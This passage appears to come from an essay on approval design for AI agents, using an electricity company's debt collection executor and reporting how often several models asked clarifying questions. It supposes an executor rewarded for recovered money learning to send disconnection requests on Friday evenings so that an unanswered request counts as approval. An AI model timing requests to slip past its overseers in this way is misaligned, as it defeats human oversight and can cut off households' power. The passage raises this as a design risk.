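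Models that chose for themselves when to ask tended to ask late. In a separate test with 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through on average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The electricity company should settle whether disconnection is possible at all before sending the first letter, and leave questions about particular households for later.

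While it waits for approval, the executor can carry on with the other customers and leave the household in question connected. The plan should also specify that the power stays on if the manager never answers. If silence counted as approval after 24 hours, an executor rewarded for recovering money could learn to send its requests on Friday evenings, when the manager is less likely to answer in time.

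Sometimes waiting for approval causes harm. If the executor has cut off a household's power by mistake, it shouldn't have to wait until Monday for permission to restore it. The plan can require approval for disconnections but let the executor reconnect a household immediately, without approval.
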